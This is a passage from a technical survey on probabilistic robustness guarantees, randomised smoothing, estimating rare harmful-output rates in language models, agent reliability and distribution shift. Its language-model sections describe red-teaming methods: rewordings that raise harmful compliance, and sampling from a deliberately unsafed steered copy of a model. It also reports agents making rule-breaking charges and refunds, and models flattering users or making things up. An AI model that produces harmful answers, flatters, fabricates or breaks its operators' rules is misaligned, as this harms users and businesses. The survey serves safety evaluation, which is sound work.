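PROVEN uses a verifier's linear bounds to calculate an upper bound on the probability of failure under random noise. The verifier's lower bound on the margin is A·x + d, which equals μ at the unperturbed image. The worst perturbation moves every pixel by ε in the harmful direction, which lowers the bound by ε Σ|Aᵢ|. An ordinary proof succeeds only if μ is larger than this reduction.

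If the pixels instead change independently and symmetrically within the same limits, most of the effects cancel. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about sums of independent quantities, then gives

P(a given rival wins) ≤ exp(−μ² / (2ε² Σ Aᵢ²)).

Suppose μ = 2 and each of 784 pixels has a weight of 0.1. The worst-case proof holds up to ε = 2/78.4 = 0.026, but the inequality keeps the probability of failure against one rival digit below 0.01% up to ε = 0.17. With ten digits there are nine rivals, so if the same bound holds for each, the total failure probability is below 0.09%.

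Real gains are smaller because the linear bound must hold throughout the ball, and it becomes looser as the ball grows. For a digit network with two layers of 20 neurons, accepting a failure probability of 0.01% raised the largest provable ε by 78.9%. For a seven-layer CIFAR-10 network, the gain was 10.6%, from 0.00189 to 0.00209. Accepting a failure probability of 95% would have raised it only to 0.00210, so the looseness of the linear bounds was the main limit on the provable ε for this network.

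The 99.99% in PROVEN's guarantee is the share of random perturbations the guarantee covers, though Weng and colleagues call it a "confidence". PROVEN draws no samples, so its bound has no sampling error.

Their results for Gaussian noise are less secure because some of the noise falls outside the ball, where the linear bounds may not hold. They therefore limit the standard deviation to ε/3, so that 99.7% of the noise stays inside. But that figure applies to each pixel separately. If 784 pixels vary independently, all of them stay inside in only about 12% of noisy images.

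Two of the 2026 competition tools, NNV and n2v, offer another kind of probabilistic verification, based on conformal prediction. This method uses results from random perturbations to bound the result of the next one. For example, if a tester has measured the margin for 9,999 random perturbations, the chance that the next margin is lower than all of them is at most 1 in 10,000. NNV's developers say their version works better on large networks than their other methods but gives only probabilistic guarantees.

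### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing can turn a probability measured under noise into a worst-case guarantee, but it does so by changing the model. In the version that Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) analysed in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, the new classifier adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation s to an image and returns the label that the original network is most likely to give. If that label has probability p, and p is above one half, the smoothed classifier gives the same label to every image within an L2 distance of

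R = s Φ⁻¹(p),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal function Φ used earlier for flat boundaries. With s = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.33 and R is about 1.16.

The derivation starts by moving the image a distance r in some direction. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, so points far ahead in that direction become more likely and points far behind become less likely. The proof assumes nothing about the original network except p, so the formula must hold even for the least favourable network possible. That network gives the label only to the points furthest behind, which lose the most probability, until they make up a share p of the original cloud.

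A flat boundary separates these points from the rest, at a distance of s Φ⁻¹(p) ahead of the original image. After the move, the boundary is closer by r, so the probability of the label is

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/s).

This stays above one half as long as r is less than s Φ⁻¹(p). A flat boundary is the worst case for a given p, so the guarantee holds for a boundary of any shape, whereas the earlier calculation assumed a flat one.

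Cohen and colleagues also prove that no larger radius is possible if the label probabilities are all that is known. Their full formula uses the probability of the second most likely label, p₂, as well:

R = (s/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(p₂)).

*Consistency Regularization for Certified Robustness of Smoothed Classifiers* (2020) explains that the simpler formula comes from replacing p₂ with its largest possible value, 1 − p. The difference matters when p is low. With s = 0.5, p = 0.6 and p₂ = 0.1, the full formula gives a radius of 0.38 and the simpler one gives 0.13.

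### What a smoothing certificate covers

Nobody can calculate p exactly, because that would require running the network on every possible noisy copy (*Input-Specific Robustness Certification for Randomized Smoothing*, 2021). Testers use a lower confidence limit instead. If 9,900 of 10,000 noisy copies get the same label, the 99.9% lower limit on p is about 98.7%, which reduces R from 1.16 to 1.11. The number of copies also limits R, which is at most 1.2 with 1,000 copies and 1.9 with 100,000, even if all the copies agree. At this confidence level, the tester may overestimate p, and so possibly the safe radius, for up to about one image in 1,000.

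The certificate applies only to the smoothed classifier, so a user who runs the original network once on each image has no guarantee. It also shows only that the label stays the same, so a tester must check separately that the label is correct.

Gaussian noise of equal size in every direction certifies only an L2 ball, though *An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) describes variants for other shapes. An L2 radius can allow very little change per pixel when an image is large. Changing all 150,528 colour values in an ImageNet picture by 0.003, less than one of the 255 steps in an ordinary image file, produces an L2 distance of 1.16.

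A larger s increases R only if the network can still recognise the noisier images. For a CIFAR-10 image, noise with s = 0.5 typically has an L2 size of about 28, or 24 times the certified radius of 1.16. The network must therefore handle noise much larger than the perturbations the certificate covers, which usually lowers its accuracy. *Towards Evading the Limits of Randomized Smoothing* (2022) discusses this trade-off and notes that testers can certify larger radii if they also use information about how the label probabilities change near the image.

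## Language models and agents whose outputs vary from run to run

When a language model samples its answers, the same prompt can succeed on one run and fail on the next. Each prompt x therefore has its own failure probability p(x), and characterising the model means describing how p(x) varies across prompts. One run per prompt can't distinguish a prompt that never fails from one that fails 1% of the time.

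In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell and colleagues measure how much a single run can miss. They sent 313 harmful requests, without any tricks for getting past safety training, to five small models trained to refuse them, and another model graded the answers. The table gives the share of requests that produced at least one harmful answer when each model answered each request once, always choosing the most likely next token, and when it sampled 10,000 answers to each request.

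| Model | One answer | 10,000 sampled answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The grader's mistakes may account for part of the increase. If it wrongly flagged 1 harmless answer in 10,000, even a perfectly safe model would appear to fail on 63% of the requests. The real false-alarm rate was probably lower. If it was the same for every request and model, it can't have been much above 1 in 50,000, because Olmo appeared to fail on only 17.9% of requests. False alarms at that rate could explain most of Olmo's result, but not those of Qwen or the two Llama models.

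### From one query to millions

Suppose a model fails on 1 query in 10 million, and users send 10 million independent queries. The chance of at least one failure is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁷)^10,000,000 ≈ 1 − e⁻¹ = 63%.

If a model fails with probability 1 in 10 million on each query, 10 million queries will produce one failure on average, but there is a 37% chance of none and a 26% chance of two or more. With 30 million queries, the chance of at least one failure rises to 95%. Liu and colleagues cite 2.5 billion ChatGPT messages a day, which would mean about 250 failures a day at this rate.

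If every query is drawn independently from the same mix of prompts, this calculation depends only on the mean failure probability. The spread of failure probabilities across prompts matters when a prompt is repeated. Suppose two models have a mean failure probability of 1 in 10,000. Model A fails at that rate on every prompt, while Model B fails 10% of the time on 1 prompt in 1,000 and never on the others.

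| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a failure when testing 10,000 prompts once each | 63% | 63% |
| Chance of a failure when testing 100 prompts 100 times each | 63% | 9.5% |
| Chance that a failed prompt fails again on the next run | 0.01% | 10% |
| Share of failures avoided by blocking the worst 0.1% of prompts | 0.1% | 100% |

A tester who runs 100 prompts many times each will probably see no failures from model B. Its failures are easier to prevent than model A's because a filter could block the few bad prompts, but they are also easier to cause on purpose. Someone who knows one of these prompts has a 65% chance of causing a failure within ten attempts, compared with 0.1% for any prompt on model A.

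### How far rewording moves the result

A prompt's failure probability is specific to its exact wording. Angell and colleagues had another model, Grok-3, reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, much as different users might, and estimated the failure probability of each version. The table shows two of the requests, one for help demeaning a person and one for help spreading prejudice.

| Request | Model | Original wording | Worst of 25 rewordings |
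|---|---|---|---|
| Demeaning a person | Phi-4 | 5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.15% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.14% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% |
| Spreading prejudice | Phi-4 | 9.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 19% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 28% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0.02% | 45% |

The last column gives the highest of 25 estimates, so a typical rewording changes the result less. The smallest estimates are uncertain, since nobody could run Phi-4 often enough to confirm a probability of 5 × 10⁻¹². The high estimates are more reliable, because ordinary sampling from the worst rewordings also produced harmful answers.

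One bad wording can account for almost all of a question's average failure probability. If 24 wordings each fail once in a million runs, a 25th fails in 19% of runs, and users choose equally among them, the mean failure probability is 0.76%. A tester who tried only one wording would probably report one in a million.

Rewording has a smaller average effect on ordinary questions, but the average does not show all the changes, as was the case in the mathematics tests by Faghih and colleagues. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) measures robustness to rewording as accuracy on reworded tasks divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. GPT-4o would score 0.95 on this measure in the mathematics tests. A model would score 1 even if rewording made it fail a tenth of the tasks and pass an equal number that it had previously failed.

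They tested agents, systems that use a language model and tools such as web browsers and databases to carry out multi-step tasks. They gave each agent five rewordings of every task and, separately, changed the format of its data and tools, for example by renaming or reordering fields. The format changes barely affected most agents. Rewording had a larger effect, which varied considerably between models. However, the format changes were only moderate and cover a small part of what an agent might encounter in use.

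### Sampling from a less safe copy

Angell and colleagues use importance sampling to estimate a prompt's failure probability with fewer runs than plain sampling needs. They draw answers from a copy of the model that they have deliberately made less safe, so harmful answers are more common. To make the copy, they average the model's internal activations separately over safe and unsafe examples, then add a multiple of the difference between the averages to the activations as the model generates text. They can keep the copy close to the original by blending the two models' next-token probabilities, or by switching to the original after the first few tokens. They choose the settings using a tenth of the requests.

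Each harmful answer is then weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy. Suppose 100 of 500 answers from the copy are harmful and have an average weight of 0.0005. The original model's estimated probability of giving a harmful answer is then 100 × 0.0005 / 500 = 0.01%. At that rate, 500 answers from the original model would include only 0.05 harmful ones on average.

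The method matched the results of 10,000 plain runs with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. Angell and colleagues also used it to estimate how often two models flattered users or made things up in response to harmless questions, with 20 questions for each. The method was at least as accurate as plain sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for flattery, the rarer behaviour.

These tests provide little evidence about very rare failures. If 10,000 plain runs contain ten failures, the 95% interval for the failure probability is 0.05% to 0.18%, so even the reference values are imprecise. The comparison also leaves out requests that produced no failure in 10,000 runs. It therefore supports estimates down to about 1 in 10,000, but not an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹².

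The main assumption is that the copy can produce every harmful answer that the original can. Blending in the original model guarantees this in theory, but if the change makes one kind of harmful answer common and leaves another rare, a few hundred samples will probably miss the rare kind. The method also needs access to the model's weights, and Angell and colleagues tested it only on single answers from models that don't reason before answering.

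### Extrapolating from mixtures of two models

Logit path extrapolation, a technique from May 2026, also starts from a less safe copy but doesn't reweight its answers. It combines the two models' logits (the raw scores that a model converts into next-token probabilities), with weight α on the original and 1 − α on the copy. It then measures how often the mixture complies with a harmful request at several values of α. In tests on a small model, Qwen 3 4B, the logarithm of this rate fell roughly in a straight line as α increased, once the rate was below 50%. Extending the line to α = 1 gives the estimate for the original model.

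For example, if the mixture complies 10% of the time at α = 0.5, 1% at 0.6 and 0.1% at 0.7, the rate falls tenfold with each step of 0.1. Extending the line to α = 1 gives a rate of one in a million, a thousandth of the lowest measured rate.

The tests used requests from a set of 200 that the model had never complied with in 100 runs. Each method had to identify which would succeed at least once in 100,000 runs. The technique matched plain sampling while using up to 30 times fewer runs, and it did better than importance sampling. The test measured only how well each method ranked the requests, so a method would have scored the same if all its estimates were 100 times too low. The factor of 30 therefore isn't comparable with the 10 to 20 that Angell and colleagues report. The importance sampling in this comparison also drew answers directly from the less safe copy, without the blending or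 tuning that Angell's team used.

The technique assumes that the line stays straight up to α = 1 and that both models fail in the same ways. Suppose the original model gives one kind of harmful answer once in a million runs and another kind 10 times in a million, but the copy gives only the first kind more often. The line would then estimate the total failure rate at one in a million, when it is actually 11 in a million.

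### Rewriting the ends of answers

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, adapt a method from statistical physics that needs no second model. It gives each answer x a score φ(x) and samples answers in proportion to

p(x) e^(−λφ(x)),

where p(x) is the answer's ordinary probability and λ sets the direction and strength of the bias. A negative λ favours high scores. To sample from this distribution, the method cuts an existing answer at some point, has the model write a new ending, and accepts or rejects the result by a Metropolis–Hastings rule. It repeats this with stronger and stronger biases, then reweights all the samples to recover the original distribution.

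Dorman and colleagues tested the method on TinyStories-8M, a model with about eight million parameters trained on simple children's stories. They estimated how often it writes hard-to-read text when continuing one fixed opening. When each method used about 400 million tokens, the new method reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower than plain sampling could. For some of the rarest scores, doubling the number of steps changed the estimate by nearly its whole value, so they regard these estimates as probably right only to the order of magnitude.

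The readability score was

4.71 × (characters per word) + 0.5 × (words per sentence) − 21.43.

Many of the highest-scoring stories were nonsense that repeated one syllable dozens of times, which the formula counts as one very long word. A text of 50 four-letter words in five sentences scores about 2, suitable for a young child. Adding one nonsense word of 150 letters raises the score to 16, above university level. These stories met the definition of failure but were not the difficult prose that the definition was meant to detect. A tester should therefore read some of the failures before reporting how often they occur.

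The method works best if the score changes gradually, so that small edits can lead towards a failure. If nearly every answer scores zero, the scores can't guide the choice of edits. For harmful content, the tester would need a substitute score that rises as an answer gets closer to being harmful.

### Copying promising partial answers

Sequential Monte Carlo methods, which are closely related to multilevel splitting, intervene while the model is generating an answer. They keep a population of partial answers, copy the promising ones, drop others, and adjust the weights so that the estimate remains valid. *Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) uses a learned function to predict which partial answers will end in the target behaviour. When the task was to generate highly toxic stories, sampling with this function needed orders of magnitude fewer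 attempts than plain sampling, which can need hundreds of thousands.

*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) points out that learning such a function is also a rare-event problem. If the failure probability is one in a million, a million ordinary runs will give about one failure to learn from. A perfect prediction made before the model has written anything would equal the failure probability, which is the number the tester is trying to find.

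Liu and colleagues avoid this training with a method called weighted ensemble sampling. At intervals, it groups similar partial answers and gives each group about the same number of copies, without changing the group's total weight. Suppose 10 of 1,000 equally weighted partial answers look likely to end in failure, so their total weight is 0.01. If the method makes 500 copies of them, each copy has a weight of 0.00002. If 50 of those copies then end in failure and no other answers do, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1%. The best versions form the groups using the model's internal activations early in the answer and a toxicity score later, when there is enough text to judge.

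Liu and colleagues compared the methods on one story prompt, using 14,336 samples per estimate and repeating each estimate 40 times. An earlier estimate from about a million plain samples gave a failure probability of 1.24 × 10⁻⁵, which is used to calculate the first row of the table.

| Method | Mean estimate (× 10⁻⁵) | Standard deviation (× 10⁻⁵) | Estimates of zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
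| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted ensemble, least variable version | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

Weighted ensemble sampling needed about half as many samples as plain sampling for the same precision. The other two methods rarely gave estimates of zero, but their estimates varied more than plain sampling's because a few were far too high. The mean estimates don't show which method is most accurate, since the differences between them are within random error. The reference value is also uncertain, because it comes from only about 13 failures.

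Weighted ensemble sampling had smaller errors than the other two methods on harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B, in all three categories shown. With 1,024 samples, its estimates varied about as much as plain sampling's would when the failure probability was 2.6%, and less than half as much when it was 0.25%. Its advantage therefore seems to depend on failures being rare.

The weighted ensembles that use internal activations also have an advantage when the definition of failure changes after the samples have been collected. On another story prompt, Liu and colleagues lowered the toxicity threshold, which made failures about seven times as common, and reused the old samples. The error rose from 3% to 58% for Angell and colleagues' method and from 8% to 61% for twisted sequential Monte Carlo, because their samples were concentrated on answers that met the old definition and included too few of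 the answers added by the new one. For the weighted ensembles, the error with the lower threshold was only 1% to 2%.

### Forecasting the worst prompts at deployment

These methods estimate the failure probability of one prompt at a time, but a deployed model receives far more prompts than anyone can test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the highest failure probabilities in a small sample of prompts to predict the highest in a much larger one. Let Q(n) be the failure probability that only 1 prompt in n exceeds. Extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums, suggests that for many distributions and large n,

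−ln Q(n) = C n^(−c),

where C and c are constants that depend on the model and the kind of prompt. They fit these to the ten highest probabilities in the sample.

For example, suppose the top 1% of a sample of 1,000 prompts have failure probabilities above 10⁻⁸ and the top 0.1% above 10⁻⁴. Increasing n tenfold, from 100 to 1,000, has halved the exponent from 8 to 4. If the exponent keeps halving with each tenfold increase, the worst of 10,000 prompts will have a failure probability of about 10⁻², and the worst of 100,000 about 10⁻¹. No prompt in the sample would be likely to fail in a few hundred runs, but a deployment with 100,000 prompts would probably include one that fails about one time in ten.

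To test the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 requests for information about each of 19 dangerous substances. They tested two Claude models and their base versions, using samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to predict the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. In most of these tests, they defined failure as producing one particular sentence, because its probability can be calculated without sampling.

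The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000. But the average error over all the tests was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If 72% of the errors were at most one order of magnitude, the other 28% must have averaged at least 3.5 orders, a factor of about 3,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the ten worst.

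In a smaller test that was closer to real use, Jones and colleagues sampled answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and counted those that contained a key piece of information. The forecasts' average error was 0.17 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 1.5. The forecasts were also right in 75% of cases about whether the worst request would succeed more than half the time.

They also forecast the chance of at least one failure when each of n prompts runs once:

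1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ).

This chance can be high even if no single prompt fails often. With 1,000 test prompts, the average error was 1.3 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.5 for the simpler method.

Extrapolation fails if the sample doesn't include the kind of prompt that causes the worst failures. Suppose 1 prompt in 5,000 is in a language for which the model had little safety training, and half of the answers to such prompts are harmful. A sample of 1,000 has an 82% chance of containing no such prompts, and the fitted curve would then describe only the other prompts. A deployment with 100,000 prompts would include about 20. Forecasts can also be wrong because the curve is fitted to only ten values, because users' prompts change over time, or because attackers adapt to the model. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts only up to a thousand times the sample size, so a forecast from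 1,000 prompts to a billion would be far beyond the range they tested.

Angell and colleagues also report accurate predictions for unseen prompts, but their test was easier. They divided their 7,725 rewordings at random and used 30% to predict the worst failure probabilities in the other 70%. Each request had 25 rewordings, so nearly every request in the second group also had a rewording in the first. The results therefore show that the method can predict the effects of new wordings of requests it has already seen, but not whether it can do so for new requests.

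### What accuracy hides about agents

An agent's behaviour can vary more than a single answer, because an early difference can change every later step. Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models as agents, from GPT-4 Turbo to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on two benchmarks. GAIA has 165 research and file-handling tasks. τ-bench simulates customer service, and they used the 26 airline tasks that earlier researchers had found to be free of errors. They ran each agent five times on every task, with the temperature set to zero where possible. Results still varied, partly because rounding in the calculations can depend on how busy the server is.

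They used twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same mix of actions, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy remains when tools fail, when data and tool formats change, and when the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a score that combines the two |
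| Safety | How often the agent keeps to the rules, and how serious its violations are |

For a task with success rate p, the consistency of outcomes is (2p − 1)², which is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails and 0 if it succeeds half the time. Suppose one agent always succeeds on 80% of tasks and always fails on the rest, while another succeeds 80% of the time on every task. Both are 80% accurate, but the first has a consistency of 1 and the second 0.36. On a randomly chosen task, the first has an 80% chance of succeeding five times in a row, and the second has a 33% chance.

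With only five runs, this metric tends to be too high because the runs often agree by chance. The second agent would score 0.49 on average instead of 0.36. An agent that fails every task also gets a perfect consistency score, so the metric is useful only alongside accuracy.

Over 24 months of model releases, overall reliability improved only moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose faster. Many agents that could solve a task did not solve it on every run. They chose similar actions from run to run but in a different order. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models can approach a task in more ways.

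Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate more closely, but on GAIA it became no better at showing which answers were wrong. If an agent is always 80% confident and succeeds 80% of the time, its confidence matches its success rate perfectly but can't help a user decide which answers to check. Errors in the benchmark can distort these metrics. When Rabanser and colleagues removed the 24 faulty tasks from τ-bench, most agents' predictability scores improved, because wrong answer keys had made correct, confident answers look overconfident.

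These results may not apply to other agents. Rabanser and colleagues used one set of tools and instructions for each benchmark. They used 26 tasks from τ-bench, so a single task changes accuracy on it by almost four percentage points. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) warns that rankings of agents can change with the sample of tasks, the grader and the software that runs the agent.

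The most common violations on τ-bench were wrong charges and refunds. Newer models broke the rules less often, and serious violations were rare. To calculate a safety score, Rabanser and colleagues multiply the violation rate by the average severity and subtract the result from 1, counting a minor violation as 0.25 and a serious one as 1. An agent with minor violations on 4% of tasks therefore scores 0.99, the same as one with serious violations on 1%. They leave safety out of the overall reliability score so that good results on other measures can't mask rare, serious harm, but a low violation rate can still mask it in the safety score. A buyer who cares about serious violations therefore needs to see their rate separately.

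## Carrying a measured failure rate over to new conditions

A failure rate measured on one mix of inputs can change when the mix changes, for example when a hospital buys a new scanner or a product launches in another country. How much it changes depends on how much more common the failing inputs become.

### The k-fold bound

Let p(x) be the probability of input x in the tests and p′(x) its probability under the new conditions. Suppose no failing input becomes more than k times likelier, so that p′(x) ≤ k p(x) wherever the model fails. Adding up the failing inputs gives

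P′(failure) = Σ p′(x) · 1{x fails} ≤ k Σ p(x) · 1{x fails} = k P(failure).

If the model's failure rate in testing was one in a million and no input becomes more than 1,000 times likelier under the new conditions, the new failure probability is at most one in a thousand. It reaches this limit only if every failing input becomes exactly 1,000 times likelier. The bound also assumes that the same outputs still count as failures, which may be false if, for example, doctors have changed the definition of a disease.

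A small shift in the input distribution can have a large effect on rare failures. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) describes an older type of bound, which says that accuracy can't change by more than the distance between the two distributions. One such distance, total variation, is the share of probability that has to move to turn one distribution into the other. In the worst case, all of that share moves from harmless inputs to failing ones. A share of 0.1% would then raise a failure rate of 5% to only 5.1%, but would raise a rate of one in a million to about one in a thousand.

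Testers seldom know k. They usually don't know which inputs fail, so they need a value of k that holds for all inputs. Small differences multiply, as in the earlier bound for deliberately wide distributions. If new users are twice as likely to choose each of 20 independent words in a prompt, the whole prompt becomes about a million times more likely. Records of past use may not help, because the inputs whose probability rises most may be too rare to appear in them.

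For an input that could never have occurred in testing, p(x) is zero and no finite k is large enough. If such inputs make up a share u of the new inputs, the bound becomes k P(failure) + u. For example, if 2% of new photographs come from a type of camera that was absent from the tests, the bound is at least 2%, however rarely the model failed in testing.

*Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) distinguishes diversity shift, in which new inputs come from a region that the training data did not cover, from correlation shift, in which a misleading association in the training data weakens or reverses. Under diversity shift, k is infinite if the tests had the same gap as the training data. Under correlation shift, k can be finite but large. Suppose 99% of the cows in a test set stand on grass and 1% on sand, and a classifier misses 40% of the cows on sand and no others, so its failure rate is 0.4%. If half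 the cows in new photographs stand on sand, each such scene becomes 50 times as likely and the failure rate rises to 20%.

### Rebuilding two test sets

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. They tried to avoid any shift by following the original procedures as closely as they could, then measured the effect of the shift that remained. They took 2,000 CIFAR-10 images from the same larger collection as the originals, and 10,000 ImageNet images from Flickr, uploaded at around the same time as the originals. The table compares error rates for the most accurate network and an older method on each dataset.

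| Dataset and model | Original error | New error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, best network | 1.6% | 4.5% | 2.8 |
| CIFAR-10, random features | 14.4% | 26.9% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet, best network | 17.1% | 27.8% | 1.6 |
| ImageNet, AlexNet | 43.5% | 56.0% | 1.3 |

The better models lost fewer percentage points, but their error rates grew by a larger factor.

Chance can't explain drops of this size, since 10,000 images give a margin of error of about one percentage point. A decade of tuning models on the same test images doesn't seem to explain them either. Such tuning should have made the newest models gain less on new images than on old ones, but each point of accuracy gained on the original images came with a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet ones. This doesn't rule out a form of overfitting that lowers every model's accuracy by the same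 amount.

Recht and colleagues think the most likely cause is a small difference in how people selected the images. For ImageNet, at least ten paid workers judged whether each candidate image showed the named object. Average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the original test set when the researchers matched the workers' selection rates to those for the original images, but 2.1 points higher when they used the images that workers selected most often. Both sets came from the same source and had wrongly labelled images removed, so the selection rule alone changed accuracy by about 14 points.

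### Accuracy on the line

Although every model did worse on the new images, the ranking of the models hardly changed. A model's original accuracy predicted its new accuracy almost perfectly, especially after converting both with Φ⁻¹, the inverse normal function used earlier for smoothing. Recht and colleagues give detailed results for seven CIFAR-10 models, and all seven fit the line

Φ⁻¹(new accuracy) = Φ⁻¹(original accuracy) − 0.45

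to within half a percentage point. For example, the line predicts that a model with an original accuracy of 93.5% will score 85.6% on the new images, and the real figure was 85.2%.

Recht and colleagues show how such a line could arise. In their example, each image has a difficulty, each model has a skill, and a model answers correctly with probability Φ(skill − difficulty). If difficulties follow a normal distribution and the new images are harder on average but vary equally in difficulty, every model's converted accuracy falls by the same amount. They offer this as an illustration, not as the true explanation.

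If the CIFAR-10 line continued to very low failure rates, a model that failed once in a million on the original images would fail about eight times in a million on the new ones. This estimate is far lower than the k-fold bound with k = 1,000, but much less reliable. No model in the data had a failure rate near one in a million, and a rare failure may have a cause, such as an unusual camera fault, that could become more common by any factor.

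Miller and colleagues looked for the same pattern in more than 3,000 models and many kinds of shift. They used R², which is 1 for a perfect fit, to measure how well a line fit the results. R² was 0.997 for another rebuilt CIFAR-10 test set, 0.996 for the rebuilt ImageNet, and 0.984 for satellite photographs from later years. Changing a network's size, training time or amount of training data moved it along the line but seldom off it.

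However, the line fitted poorly on Camelyon17, a dataset of tissue images in which models look for tumours. Its shifted test set comes from a hospital absent from the training data. Models that were 95% accurate on the original hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, no better than guessing, to 95% on the new one. The line also fitted poorly when Miller and colleagues added independent Gaussian noise to each pixel of CIFAR-10 images, with an R² of 0.44. When they gave the noise the same correlations between pixels as in real images, R² rose to 0.93.

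This agrees with their theory, which derives a line for two classes that form Gaussian clouds. The derivation assumes that the shift preserves the clouds' shape and moves them in a direction unrelated to the trained model. An attacker who knows the model can choose the direction, so the line can't be relied on under attack.

### Effective robustness

Since more accurate models usually do better after a shift too, a high score on shifted data doesn't show that a training method has made a model more robust. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore define effective robustness as

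ρ = acc₂ − β(acc₁),

where acc₁ and acc₂ are the model's accuracy before and after the shift, and β(acc₁) is the accuracy after the shift that one would expect from an ordinary model with the same original accuracy.

Under Recht and colleagues' straight-line fit for ImageNet, β(x) = 1.11x − 20.2%, an ordinary model with 80% accuracy on the original test set should score 68.6% on the new images. If a specially trained model with the same original accuracy scores 71%, its effective robustness is 2.4 points. A model that scores 84% before the shift and 73% after it has an effective robustness of about zero, but it makes fewer mistakes than the specially trained model on both test sets and would usually be the better choice.

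Taori and colleagues therefore also report relative robustness, which is how much a training method changes a model's accuracy on shifted data compared with the same model trained without it. On one test made from neighbouring video frames, adversarially trained networks had an average effective robustness of 6.7 points. But for networks based on ResNet-50, the average relative robustness was −8.5 points, so adversarial training had made them less accurate on the shifted test, on average.

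Taori and colleagues evaluated 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions to test whether robustness to artificial damage predicts robustness to natural shifts. Among the models with special training or extra data, effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet had a correlation of only 0.24 with robustness to image corruptions and −0.05 with robustness to adversarial attacks. A good average on a catalogue like ImageNet-C is therefore weak evidence that a model will perform well on new photographs.

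These correlations use averages over many kinds of corruption, and some kinds are more informative than others. Taori and colleagues found higher correlations for brightness and Gaussian blur, though training on those corruptions did not produce much effective robustness. *Using Synthetic Corruptions to Measure Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts* (2021) gives a method for choosing sets of corruptions that predict natural robustness better than existing benchmarks do.

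Training on larger and more varied datasets was the only approach that improved robustness to several natural shifts, but it did not do so reliably. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt ImageNet from 8.6 to 7.5 points. Another network, trained on 300 million images, had an effective robustness of −0.23 points.

### When the line reverses

A model can also become less accurate on shifted data as it becomes more accurate on the original data. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found this on Camelyon17. They retrained the final layer of ten trained networks many times each, for one to ten passes through the data. Within nearly every network, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on the original hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was hidden when only the ten-pass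 versions of all ten networks were plotted together. They argue that earlier studies missed such reversals by comparing too narrow a range of models. They also found reversals, to varying degrees, on four of five other datasets.

Wrong labels in the training data can make the relationship between original and shifted accuracy negative. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, trained more than 400 networks on satellite images in which the region was a misleading clue to the label. When they corrupted labels with probability 0.5 and trained the networks until they had memorised every label, networks with higher original accuracy tended to have lower shifted accuracy. The relationship was positive when the labels were correct or when training stopped before the networks had memorised the wrong ones.

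Sanyal and colleagues explain that a network can memorise a wrong label only by using irrelevant details of the image, so a shift that changes those details can change the network's answer. More training data doesn't necessarily help. If 1% of labels are wrong, a set of 10,000 examples contains 100 wrong labels to memorise, and a set of a million contains 10,000. In their simulations with wrong labels, larger datasets raised accuracy on the original data but lowered it on the shifted data.

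Models with higher original accuracy can also do better on a shifted test set as a whole but worse on a subset containing most of its images. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched shifted test sets for subsets on which the relationship reverses. For chest X-rays from a new hospital system, the correlation between original and shifted accuracy was 0.86 over all 71,433 images, but −0.60 over a subset of 55,000.

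One model can be more accurate than another on shifted images overall but less accurate on a group that contains most of them. In an invented example, model B is more accurate than model A on the original data. On 77% of the shifted images, A scores 60% and B 57%, while on the other 23%, A scores 40% and B 70%. Over all the shifted images, B therefore scores 60.0% and A 55.4%.

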